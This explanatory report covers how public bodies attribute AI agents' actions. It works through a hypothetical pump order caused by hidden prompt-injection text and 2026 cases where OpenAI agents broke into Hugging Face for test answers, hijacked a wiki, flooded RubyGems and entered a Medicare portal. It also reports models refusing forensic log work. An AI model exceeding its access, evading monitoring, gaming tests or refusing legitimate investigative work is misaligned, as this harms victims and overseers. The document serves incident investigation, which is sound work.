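# Training government and military bodies to attribute the actions of AI systems

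## What it means to attribute an AI system's action, and which public bodies must do it

Attributing an AI system's action means establishing which system acted, who was operating it, why it acted as it did, and who is answerable for the result. Because the word "attribution" covers all four findings, it is easy to mistake progress on one for progress on another. Public bodies have to attribute an action when an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Accident investigators want to know what would prevent a repeat, prosecutors want to know whether a person committed a crime, and intelligence agencies want to know whether a foreign government was behind it. They all start from much the same evidence, mostly computer records, and most of them developed their methods for older machines and human suspects.

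### Agents, models and transcripts

A *model* is the trained core of a modern AI system. It is a very large mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and its numerical settings come from processing huge amounts of text and other data. An *AI agent* is a model run in a loop with tools, such as a browser, a code interpreter or another computer. Software gives the model a task, then repeatedly carries out the action named in the model's output and feeds back the result until the task ends. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. A company that sells access to a model may run thousands of instances at once, all with identical settings, for unrelated customers. The *developer* is whoever trained the model, and the *operator* is whoever was running it when it acted. They may be the same body.

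A *transcript* is the record of one agent run. It holds the instructions, the actions, the results and, if someone kept it, the model's written reasoning. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined the open-source assistant OpenClaw by comparing disk images taken before and after each action. The transcripts were the richest evidence on the machine. They listed each tool use with its details and timestamp, and with some providers' models they also contained passages that the user never saw.

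Those passages include the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It is the closest thing an investigator has to a statement of intent, but it is unreliable. Gruber and Hilgert note that providers increasingly encrypt the full reasoning and release only a summary, and that models often leave out cues that shaped their answers. OpenClaw also kept no copy of the exact input the model received at each step, and the files that input came from may have changed by the time anyone looks.

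### One unauthorised order

Suppose a regional health authority buys supplies through an AI agent. A software firm built the agent on a large developer's model and sells it. One Sunday night, a supplier receives an order for 600 infusion pumps that nobody at the authority approved.

The supplier might know which system placed the order but not who operated it. The order carries the software firm's product tag, but forty public bodies run that product through a shared purchasing portal, and any of them could have sent it. Or the supplier might know the operator but not the system, because the order came from the authority's own login, where the authority runs agents from two rival firms and neither kept logs. Or a technician might find hidden text on the supplier's catalogue page, aimed at automated buyers, that raises any order of pumps to 600. That would explain the order's size, but someone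 would still have to trace which agent read the page and whose it was.

An authority can be answerable for an invoice before any of this is settled, because its supply contract may oblige it to pay for whatever is ordered through its login. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, takes a similar approach. If the parties have agreed a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure determines whose action it was. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome surprised them. Under an optional article, the buyer does not have to honour an order it could not reasonably have expected if the supplier knew, or should have known, that this was the case. The attribution rule only identifies the person behind an output, and other law determines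 the legal consequences, including liability.

Blame for the pump order is a broader question than who pays the supplier. Investigators might establish that the authority's agent placed the order because of the hidden text, that a manager had switched off the approval step to save time, that the software firm had advertised a filter against such text, and that the developer's own tests had shown the model acting on such text one time in fifty. The authority, the software firm, the developer and whoever planted the text would all have contributed. Even with these facts established, choosing whom to blame would take a legal judgement or, in a scandal, a political one, which the logs cannot supply.

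The choice still depends on the facts. A team that missed the hidden text would probably have blamed the model, and the authority would have replaced the model and kept the weakness. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study of this kind of error, in which tampering with a memory shared by several agents was mistaken for misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Identity records can also point to the wrong person. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe China's national identity system for agents, which some of their own institutions run. The system links an action to an agent and the agent to a legal person. They concede that this person may not be the one responsible, because someone else may be using them as a front.

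### What is different about agents

Programmers wrote the rules of older software, so an investigator with the source code could in principle find the line that set the quantity to 600. A model has no such line because it learned its behaviour from data. *AI and the Law* (2025), from the Law Commission of England and Wales, explains that even a model's developers find it difficult to know why it produces a given output.

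The same request also does not always produce the same result. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could, but OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. When they requested a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file. They trace the variation to randomness in the model's output, small differences in the material the software assembles for the model each time, and outside services whose responses change. Configuration files, stored passwords and folder layouts stayed the same, so ordinary computer forensics can handle part of the evidence. The rest needs more care. Even if the health authority reruns its agent and the agent orders the right number of pumps, the agent may still have caused the original error.

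It is also hard to tell which copy of a model acted. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) points out that the victim of a harmful agent has records of what the agent did, while the company hosting the model has logs of sessions and accounts, and neither can match the two alone. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the two companies learned which agent was responsible only once their separate investigations connected. The hosting company logs the text that goes into and comes out of the model, but it cannot see what the agent does in the outside world, or the tools and surrounding software, which the operator controls.

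The last difference is the number of companies involved. The Law Commission lists seven stages in making and running an AI system, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product, and each may involve a separate firm in a separate country. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a harmful action that follows 30 reasoning steps and 12 uses of tools, and finds that no link in the chain from developer to tool is obviously responsible. It adds that attackers can exploit this by designing an attack to spread responsibility as widely as possible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether the fault in one of its cases lies with the agent, the people who built its software framework and gave it unrestricted command of a computer, or the company that trained the model.

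The Law Commission is less worried about long supply chains than the computer scientists are. Such chains are not new, and English law has dealt with them since Donoghue v Stevenson, in which the producer of a bottle of ginger beer, not the retailer, had to answer for a snail in it. That seems right, but with an AI system there may be nobody who can show how the fault arose.

### Two other uses of the word

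In cybersecurity, attribution usually means naming an attacker, often a hostile state. Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack reaches a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman. The man at the keyboard is in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head is a close friend of a Russian security officer who has recently complained about the San Francisco site. Which kind of attribution matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. Lin treats ultimate responsibility as largely a legal and political question.

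So far this resembles the AI case, but the starting assumption differs. In Lin's account, attribution normally becomes a concern once someone has determined that there was foul play. An AI agent, however, may break into a computer because its operator told it to, because it read planted text, or because breaking in was a shortcut to some innocent goal. Investigators therefore also have to find out whether anyone meant harm.

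Machine-learning researchers use "attribution" differently, to mean scoring how much each feature of an input, such as a word or a patch of an image, contributed to an output. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports research that found such scores insufficient for agents. Explaining why an agent took one step requires a causal analysis of all the steps before it.

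### Attacks on AI systems and harm caused by them

The US standards agency, NIST, is working on its own incident guidance. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, gives working definitions for two proposed categories. In an *AI cybersecurity incident*, the AI system is the target, as when someone steals a model, poisons its training data or plants instructions in material it will read (prompt injection). In an *AI-induced incident*, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. This covers criminals and states misusing a model as well as a model going wrong on its own. NIST plans to update existing cyber-response practice for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis on national security and public safety.

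The order for 600 pumps belongs in both categories, because someone attacked the agent and the agent then did damage. An official who has to pick one is guessing at the cause, and the guess may decide which team gets the case. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), another NIST presentation, raised further awkward cases. AI that makes an attacker's phishing emails more convincing falls outside the cybersecurity definition. In some incidents only the attacker uses AI, so it is unclear what AI guidance the victim's response team needs.

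Near misses may also go unreported. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions, including the EU's, require actual harm, whereas the public AI Incident Database also counts events that nearly caused it. Under the narrower definitions, an authority that cancels the pumps in time may have nothing to report.

### Who has to make the findings, and to what standard

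Transport safety investigators have the narrowest brief. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. It looks for the "cause or probable cause" under the federal regulation in CustomsMobile's *Investigative hearings*, which is different from the probable cause that American police need for an arrest. Its investigations have no opposing sides, and under the companion rule in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* they are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. If an AI system contributes to a crash, the NTSB needs to know only which system it was, who was running it and why it acted.

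Regulators often have to act before the cause of an incident is certain. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the system or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues give shorter limits of ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The regulator therefore receives a company's early view of the cause and needs staff who can test it.

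California's SB 53 poses a harder problem, because deciding whether one kind of incident is reportable requires a view of why the model behaved as it did. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable) must report if the model uses deceptive techniques to get round the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The incident is reportable even if no harm results. New York has adopted the same definition.

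Police and prosecutors must meet the highest standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, and for most offences they must also prove the defendant's state of mind. The defendant cannot be the AI system, which has no legal personality. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system handles all its messages to investors, learns that false statements sell better, and sends them without human review. The offence requires that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about it. Transcripts would document the false statements but provide little evidence of what the directors knew. To establish that, a detective would want test reports, complaints, and minutes of the meeting where the company decided to remove human review.

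A civil claim usually needs only to be proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. In negligence, the claimant must still show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct and that it was reasonably foreseeable. Not knowing why the system acted, as in the Law Commission's example of a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover, weakens the "but for" argument more than the foreseeability argument, because English law does not require the exact mechanism to have been foreseeable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by a group of barristers, covers only non-deliberate harms, so someone has to rule out a deliberate act before relying on it.

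Cyber and intelligence agencies have no single threshold of certainty for attribution. Blocking a hostile machine takes much less certainty than publicly accusing a government. According to Lin, every attribution judgement carries some uncertainty, and US agencies commonly label theirs as low, moderate or high confidence.

AI institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test advanced models and can give the other bodies technical help, but they do not decide who is liable. Raunak and Cihon quote the US government's AI Action Plan, which has NIST and CAISI working with industry to include AI in response standards and in the "fly-away kits" of incident response teams. According to Japan AISI, that country's AI safety institute, the effort is needed because existing response frameworks do not adequately deal with decisions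 whose rationale nobody can observe. An institute works to scientific standards, and its answer may well be a rate, such as a model placing the wrong order in 7 of 200 reruns. A court or a minister then has to decide what that rate proves.

Military investigators may have to work to several of these standards in one case. After a strike that went wrong, they have to establish whether the AI system worked as designed, what the crew saw on their screens and what the commander had authorised. An administrative inquiry usually decides what is more likely than not, while a court martial applies the criminal standard. A commander deciding whether to use the system again that night has to do so before either reaches a finding.

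The number of investigators needed depends on the number of incidents. Chocron and colleagues consider existing methods sufficient for individual cases, since investigators can already combine platform records, server logs, money trails and legal orders, but they worry about the volume of cases. They cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents built for specific tasks will be in 40% of business applications by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. At present, every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. They propose a faster technical way to trace an observed action to the customer account behind it. Even if this works at scale, it identifies only the operator, and someone still has to work out why the agent ordered 600 pumps.

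## Identifying which AI system acted and who was running it

Before anyone can ask why an agent ordered 600 infusion pumps, someone has to notice the order, save the records, work out that software rather than a clerk placed it, and trace that software to a model and to whoever was running it. Four incidents in 2026 tested these steps. Agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, turned a German wiki into a message board, flooded the public code library RubyGems, broke into Hugging Face and got into an Australian government statistics website. Outside researchers named OpenAI in the first two cases before the company said anything publicly, while the victims in the other two learned from OpenAI that its agents were responsible.

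### Noticing the event and keeping the records

An AI agent's break-in can be hard to spot because most of what the agent tries fails. Hugging Face's defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems, and the one successful path was mixed in with many failed ones, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. The evidence at this stage is ordinary monitoring data, such as server logs, login records and traffic volumes. The analyst reviewing it needs to know what normal traffic looks like and have the authority to alert someone at any hour.

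People often see an AI system's activity without recognising what it is. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that moderators of the German site DseWiki were deleting the agents' pages by June, but The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* dates the discovery of what was going on to late August. OpenAI had a similar lapse. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic inside its research network. Responders traced the traffic to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were passing notes through a shared software store, but OpenAI's technical report says the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

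Once someone notices an intrusion, cleaning up after it can destroy evidence. RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious packages, and Hugging Face rebuilt the machines the intruder had reached. Both steps were sensible, but before such work begins, a forensic technician needs to copy the disks and logs, record who has handled the copies, and note which time zone each clock used. Press accounts give both 18 and 19 June as the date of the Australian breach, probably because it happened in the early morning in Canberra, when it was still the previous day in California.

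SANS, a security training organisation, warns that an agent can unintentionally fabricate evidence in bulk, and advises victims to rebuild from clean copies rather than reconstruct an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. That suits a company that wants to resume work quickly. An investigator who has to name an operator still needs the reconstruction, and has to check every success the agent recorded in its notes against the victim's own logs.

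### A person, a script or an agent

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that only the speed and autonomy of the attack on Hugging Face were new, not the techniques. Tempo is therefore a useful clue to whether a person, a script or an agent acted. People pause to type and to sleep. An ordinary script is fast but repeats itself, whereas an agent can work at machine speed and still write something new after each failure. These differences show up in the timestamps, the variation between commands, and any comments or messages the intruder leaves. Interpreting them takes someone who has both analysed malicious software and watched agents work.

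The wording of the code is a weaker clue. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, ran some of the packages through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, which rated them entirely AI-generated. They count this as evidence of an agent swarm, though not of OpenAI's involvement. Even the claim about a swarm goes a little far, because a person can ask a chatbot for malicious code and upload it with a script. A comment in one package is more telling, because it described the code as malicious and named Southwark, the London borough whose documents the code was fetching, and a human attacker has little reason to write that down.

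Rough numbers help investigators combine such clues. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 (20%) that an agent carried out an intrusion. The logs show 60 hours of activity without a pause, which the investigator judges six times as likely with an agent as with a person or an ordinary script. Multiplying the odds by this figure, called the clue's *likelihood ratio*, gives 6 to 4, or 60%. The logs also show that the intruder dropped each failed approach within seconds and tried another. If the investigator gives this clue a ratio of 5, the odds become 30 to 4, or 88%.

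Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the clues are independent under each hypothesis. Working without a pause would have to make quick switching neither more nor less common among agents, and likewise among people and scripts taken together. The clues are not independent here, because quick switching is evidence against a person at a keyboard, and the 60 hours had already nearly ruled that out. The remaining alternative is a script, and a script with a list of fallbacks also switches quickly. If the second clue has a ratio of only 1.5 once the first is known, the odds that an agent was involved are 9 to 4, or 69%. The chance that no agent was involved is then nearly one in three, compared with about one in eight when the clues are treated as independent.

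### From the agent to a model and an operator

The best evidence of which model acted is the provider's record of which model answered which request. Without it, a machine-learning engineer can look for a model's name in files the agent left behind, or run candidate models on a similar task and compare their behavior with the agent's. Neither method would have identified the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face case, because it was an internal research prototype and nobody outside OpenAI had a copy to compare. Even OpenAI took time to state clearly how many models were involved. Its first statement said they included two that it described. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that the models involved were the two it had "mentioned", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The later technical report says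 there were two.

To find the operator, investigators collect usernames, email addresses, internet addresses and payment records, and match them to the session logs of whoever hosted the model. This is ordinary cyber-investigation work, plus a lawyer who can compel the host to hand over its records. The wiki and RubyGems cases show how far outsiders can get without that power:

- About half of the wiki accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Hundreds of RubyGems packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen gave it as their author.
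- The RubyGems agents fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents and used the same retrieval methods, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* recounts.
- Some of the wider activity came from internet addresses at Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.
- The wiki activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site that researchers tied to OpenAI.

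The names are the most striking of these clues but should carry the least weight, since anyone can type "oai". Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics carried forged traces pointing to North Korea, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The cloud addresses do little to narrow down who was responsible, because Microsoft has a vast number of customers. Willison (2026), in a post also called *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the overlap in files and methods the most convincing. That seems right, because to fake it a copycat would have had to be watching an obscure German wiki in May, months before anyone wrote about it.

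Later findings relied on earlier ones. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, describe six investigators or groups who found agent messages on more than ten further websites. Many of them had searched for strings of text first seen on the German wiki, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent confirmations. In September a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that agents had also probed Hugging Face in May. A threat researcher at the security firm SentinelOne told Reuters, for *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026), that this matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". That comparison depends on the earlier identifications being correct. If the first had been wrong, the later ones could have repeated the mistake, though OpenAI has since confirmed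 the wiki and RubyGems cases.

An account can also belong to someone uninvolved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used passwords and access keys that other people had accidentally exposed online, and they staged the attack from a computer that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left unsecured. An investigator who traced only the internet addresses would have been led to that customer. Early reports said that the agents had broken into Modal's own systems, and Hugging Face had to amend its description of the attack to clear the company.

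### How sure is sure enough

People who investigate state-backed hacking have argued over such evidence for decades. The standard academic account, *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, treats attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty rather than a yes-or-no question. The result depends on the time and resources available and on the attacker's mistakes. The work has three levels. Technical analysts ask how the intrusion worked, operational analysts ask what kind of campaign it belonged to and what skills and preparation it needed, and strategic analysts ask who was behind it and why. Analysts should check the findings at each level against the others, and re-examine a finding that fits the malware but makes no political sense.

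US intelligence agencies use standard terms to report their confidence in an attribution. In its 2018 guide to cyber attribution, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reserves *high confidence* for evidence that leaves no reasonable alternative. *Moderate confidence* means that the evidence is clear and convincing, and other explanations have only circumstantial support. *Low confidence* means that more than half of the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps. By these definitions, the RubyGems finding probably deserved moderate confidence before OpenAI confirmed it, because another laboratory or a prankster could have been responsible but nobody had produced evidence of either.

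The agencies rate confidence and probability on separate scales. On the probability scale, "very likely" means 80 to 95% and "likely" means 55 to 80%, so the overlap between two clues in the worked example would change the word an official reads. An analyst could judge it very likely that an agent acted but have low confidence in that judgement because the ratios were guesses and half the logs were missing. The agencies' analytic standards forbid stating a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence because readers confuse the two.

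Analysts usually use motive to narrow the list of suspects, and the 2018 guide lists intent as one of its main indicators, but this part of the method transfers badly to AI agents. In the RubyGems attack, someone had apparently gone to great trouble to collect council documents that anyone could download. Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer but could not say what it was for. A research exercise set for an AI model would explain the campaign, which made no sense as crime or espionage. Analysts who start by asking who gains from an attack therefore need to consider that it may be a developer's test.

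### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents broke into its servers to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed it when a language model that sorts its security alerts linked several of them. Hugging Face expelled the intruder, reported the break-in to law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July.

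By then the company had settled the third step. It had logged more than 17,000 events across many short-lived computing environments and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible. It said it did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or a freely downloadable one with none. Both suggestions were wrong, because the models were OpenAI's own and OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards for the test.

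OpenAI did not know at first either that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its security staff detected suspicious activity in their network on 19 July and found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the things the agents had collected. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, and that this was how OpenAI realised the two incidents were one. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

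Accounts of the first contact differ. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the attack had affected it. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the companies first spoke about the hack on or around 20 July. The report cites a Hugging Face co-founder and three other sources. If the earlier contact took place, it did not establish the link.

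Hugging Face followed with a fuller reconstruction on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. While expelling the intruder, Hugging Face had retrieved some of the agent's logs from the outside computer that the agent used as a base, and it matched those logs with its own records. Doing this by hand was impractical, so the company used AI. It first tried Anthropic's commercial models, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in-house. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident, and a public investigating body would need one for the same reasons.

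On its own, the victim, Hugging Face, could establish that an agent had acted, when it acted, and what it touched. It might also have narrowed down who was running it. The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to two cybersecurity tests, which suggests that someone was testing a model, and few organisations had a model capable of this intrusion. Police with legal orders might also have traced the connections back from the hijacked computer. But Hugging Face was already working with OpenAI when it published the full timeline, so it is unclear how much it would have learned without help. It could not have counted the agents. Its report refers to "the agent", while Redwood Research, which investigated with the evaluation group METR and had access inside OpenAI, found that about 700 had taken part.

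### The Medicare statistics portal, June 2026

In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the intrusion. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal holds aggregate figures and no patient histories. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

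| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the weakness is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the national signals agency is told |
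| 19 September or thereabouts | The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It took another four weeks to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. The email was presented as a report of a security weakness, so staff checked whether the weakness existed, which is the right response to a tip from a hobbyist. But OpenAI also admitted in the email that somebody had already used the weakness to get in, and staff should have told someone senior about that the same day.

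OpenAI had identified the agent as its own, so nobody had to work out whose it was. It was harder to establish what the agent had done. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the website and found that its own code sent visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent might only have gone where the site directed it. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. OpenAI's email, which the press obtained later, makes it hard to believe that the agent only followed the site's directions, because it describes the model reading parts of internal program files and creating a small test file on the server.

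The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government would seek advice on whether to refer the matter to the police, and that the inquiry would examine why official systems had missed the breach, the Cyprus Mail reported. The federal police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of press reports. No other body had the power to compel OpenAI to hand over its records for a criminal case.

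The portal's logs may have recorded the agent's unusual requests and the addresses they came from, but someone would have had to check the logs, and an address might have led only to a cloud company. Outside researchers like Kitts and colleagues had no public record of the agent to search. They found the wiki and RubyGems agents because those agents posted thousands of messages and packages in public. When an agent just reads files, only the site's owner and the agent's operator can see its activity.

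### Agent identifiers and providers' records

An operator's records are useful only if somebody searches them. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role from the outside researchers. Several proposals would speed up or automate the process of linking an action to its operator.

Some schemes give the agent an identity it can show. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes binding an agent's identity to a person or company, so that anyone dealing with the agent knows who is behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, extends the standards behind "log in with" buttons. The agent would carry one credential for itself, one for its user and one stating what the user has allowed it to do. A third scheme, Web Bot Auth, is the closest to everyday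 use. A bot signs each request to a website with a cryptographic key, and the site checks the signature against a public list. Engineers are drafting it at the IETF, the main internet standards body, and OpenAI's consumer ChatGPT agent already signs its requests this way. NIST asked for comments on agent identity in February 2026. China's national system, which He and colleagues describe, goes furthest by tying agents to legal persons.

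Signed requests would have helped in Australia. The agent was doing web research that OpenAI had set it, so investigators could have identified the company from a signature in the portal's logs on 19 June, provided that OpenAI signed its internal traffic as well as its customers'. Signing would have helped Hugging Face much less, because those agents reached the internet by a route that OpenAI did not know about, where nothing would have signed their requests, and then used other people's credentials. An identifier works for an agent that stays inside its operator's controls, but investigators will often be dealing with one that has escaped them. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on a private machine can also omit the identifier. Websites could refuse unsigned agents, but an agent can pass itself off as a person with a browser.

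Record-keeping is less ambitious and probably more useful. OpenAI's technical report lists poor attribution of a model's network activity among the risks its test environment was meant to control. Yet many of the agents there shared a single password for the software store, so a log of its use could not by itself show which agent had acted. OpenAI removed the shared password from new research work in early July. Giving each run its own credential takes little work and lets an investigator trace a single log entry to the run that produced it.

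Few laws so far specify how long such records must be kept. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That would cover the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, but the Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, and all four incidents seem to have begun during such work.

Both identifiers and longer records also expose people who have done nothing wrong. An agent's transcript may contain its user's medical questions, business plans and passwords, and a permanent identifier would let websites follow one person's agent from site to site. In 2025 a US judge hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI opposed the order on privacy grounds, and the order ended that autumn. One compromise is to show websites only a random-looking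 code, which the provider can connect to a customer when a court requires it. This protects users' privacy from websites but not from the provider or the state, and investigators still depend on the provider's records.

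## Establishing why the system acted as it did

After investigators have shown that the health authority's own agent ordered the 600 infusion pumps, they still have to explain why. This means finding the order's *causal factors*, the conditions without which it would not have happened or would have done less damage. An incident usually has several, and in this case they included the hidden text on the catalogue page and the missing approval step.

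### Sorting the possible causes

Aviation investigators have a standard scheme that sorts the human causes of accidents into four levels, from a pilot's unsafe act up to the airline's management. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to agents and propose three groups of causes:

- *System factors* are the same wherever the agent runs. They include the training data and feedback, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to its tools.
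- *Contextual factors* belong to the occasion, such as a vague task, a faulty tool, excessive permissions or a web page with planted instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook an input, misinterpret it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. The label describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

Two chatbot failures from 2025 show why the distinction matters. In April, OpenAI's GPT-4o model began flattering users after an update. The company's best explanation was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined badly. In May, the Grok chatbot started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which its developer, xAI, traced to a change in the system prompt. Both causes were system factors, and in both cases users saw a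 chatbot suddenly behave strangely, but OpenAI had to rethink its training while xAI had to delete an instruction.

Different records test different causes. For the pump order, the main candidates would be these:

| Possible cause | Group | Record to check | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software firm's filter missed the hidden text | System | Scaffolding logs and change log | The page went through unflagged |
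| Someone planted text on the catalogue page | Contextual | The page as the agent received it | The text was there on Sunday night |
| The model misread 60 as 600 | Cognitive | Full transcript | The request has 60 and the next step has 600 |

Ezell and colleagues find that records of the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and details such as timestamps are relevant to all three groups, while a system prompt or a tool's manual is relevant to only one.

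Their scheme has no separate category for the manager who switched off the approval step, although the aviation scheme gives two of its four levels to supervision and management. Sidhu and colleagues partly fill this gap by proposing that organisations preserve records of who could approve what, which risks they had accepted and what they changed after the system went into use.

Outsiders seldom get the information they need to establish why a system acted as it did. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, and to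 judge whether the fix was adequate, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change log for Copilot's defences.

The records may also be gone. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved customers arrange for nothing to be kept. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where an agent can spend money or use someone's accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem, and the pump agent would meet that condition.

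### What METR wants outside investigators to ask

The evaluation group METR published a more demanding list on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR was concerned with *propensities*. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a researcher at UK AISI, uses the word for what models will try to do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's questions and, separately, the access it wants for outside researchers. Matched up, they look like this:

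| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, in what conditions and with which safeguards on? | Full transcripts or the original environments, and staff interviews |
| How did the agent's reasoning change, did it deceive anyone, and did copies of the model collude? | Full transcripts, including written reasoning |
| Would it have done something worse in other circumstances? | Running every model involved on similar tasks |
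| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Searches of the training data, and staff interviews |
| Would the developer's planned fix deal with the cause? | Running the corrected model and, ideally, retraining without part of the data |

Investigators would search the training data with a language model, because there is far too much for people to read. They would have it sort the training episodes by the answer to a question, such as whether the agent got round a restriction. This would show how often similar behaviour occurred in training, but it would not prove that those episodes taught the model under investigation to break into Hugging Face. A more direct test, known as *ablation*, is to retrain that model without the episodes and compare the two versions. This is expensive for a large model, and a cheaper test on a small model may give a different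 answer.

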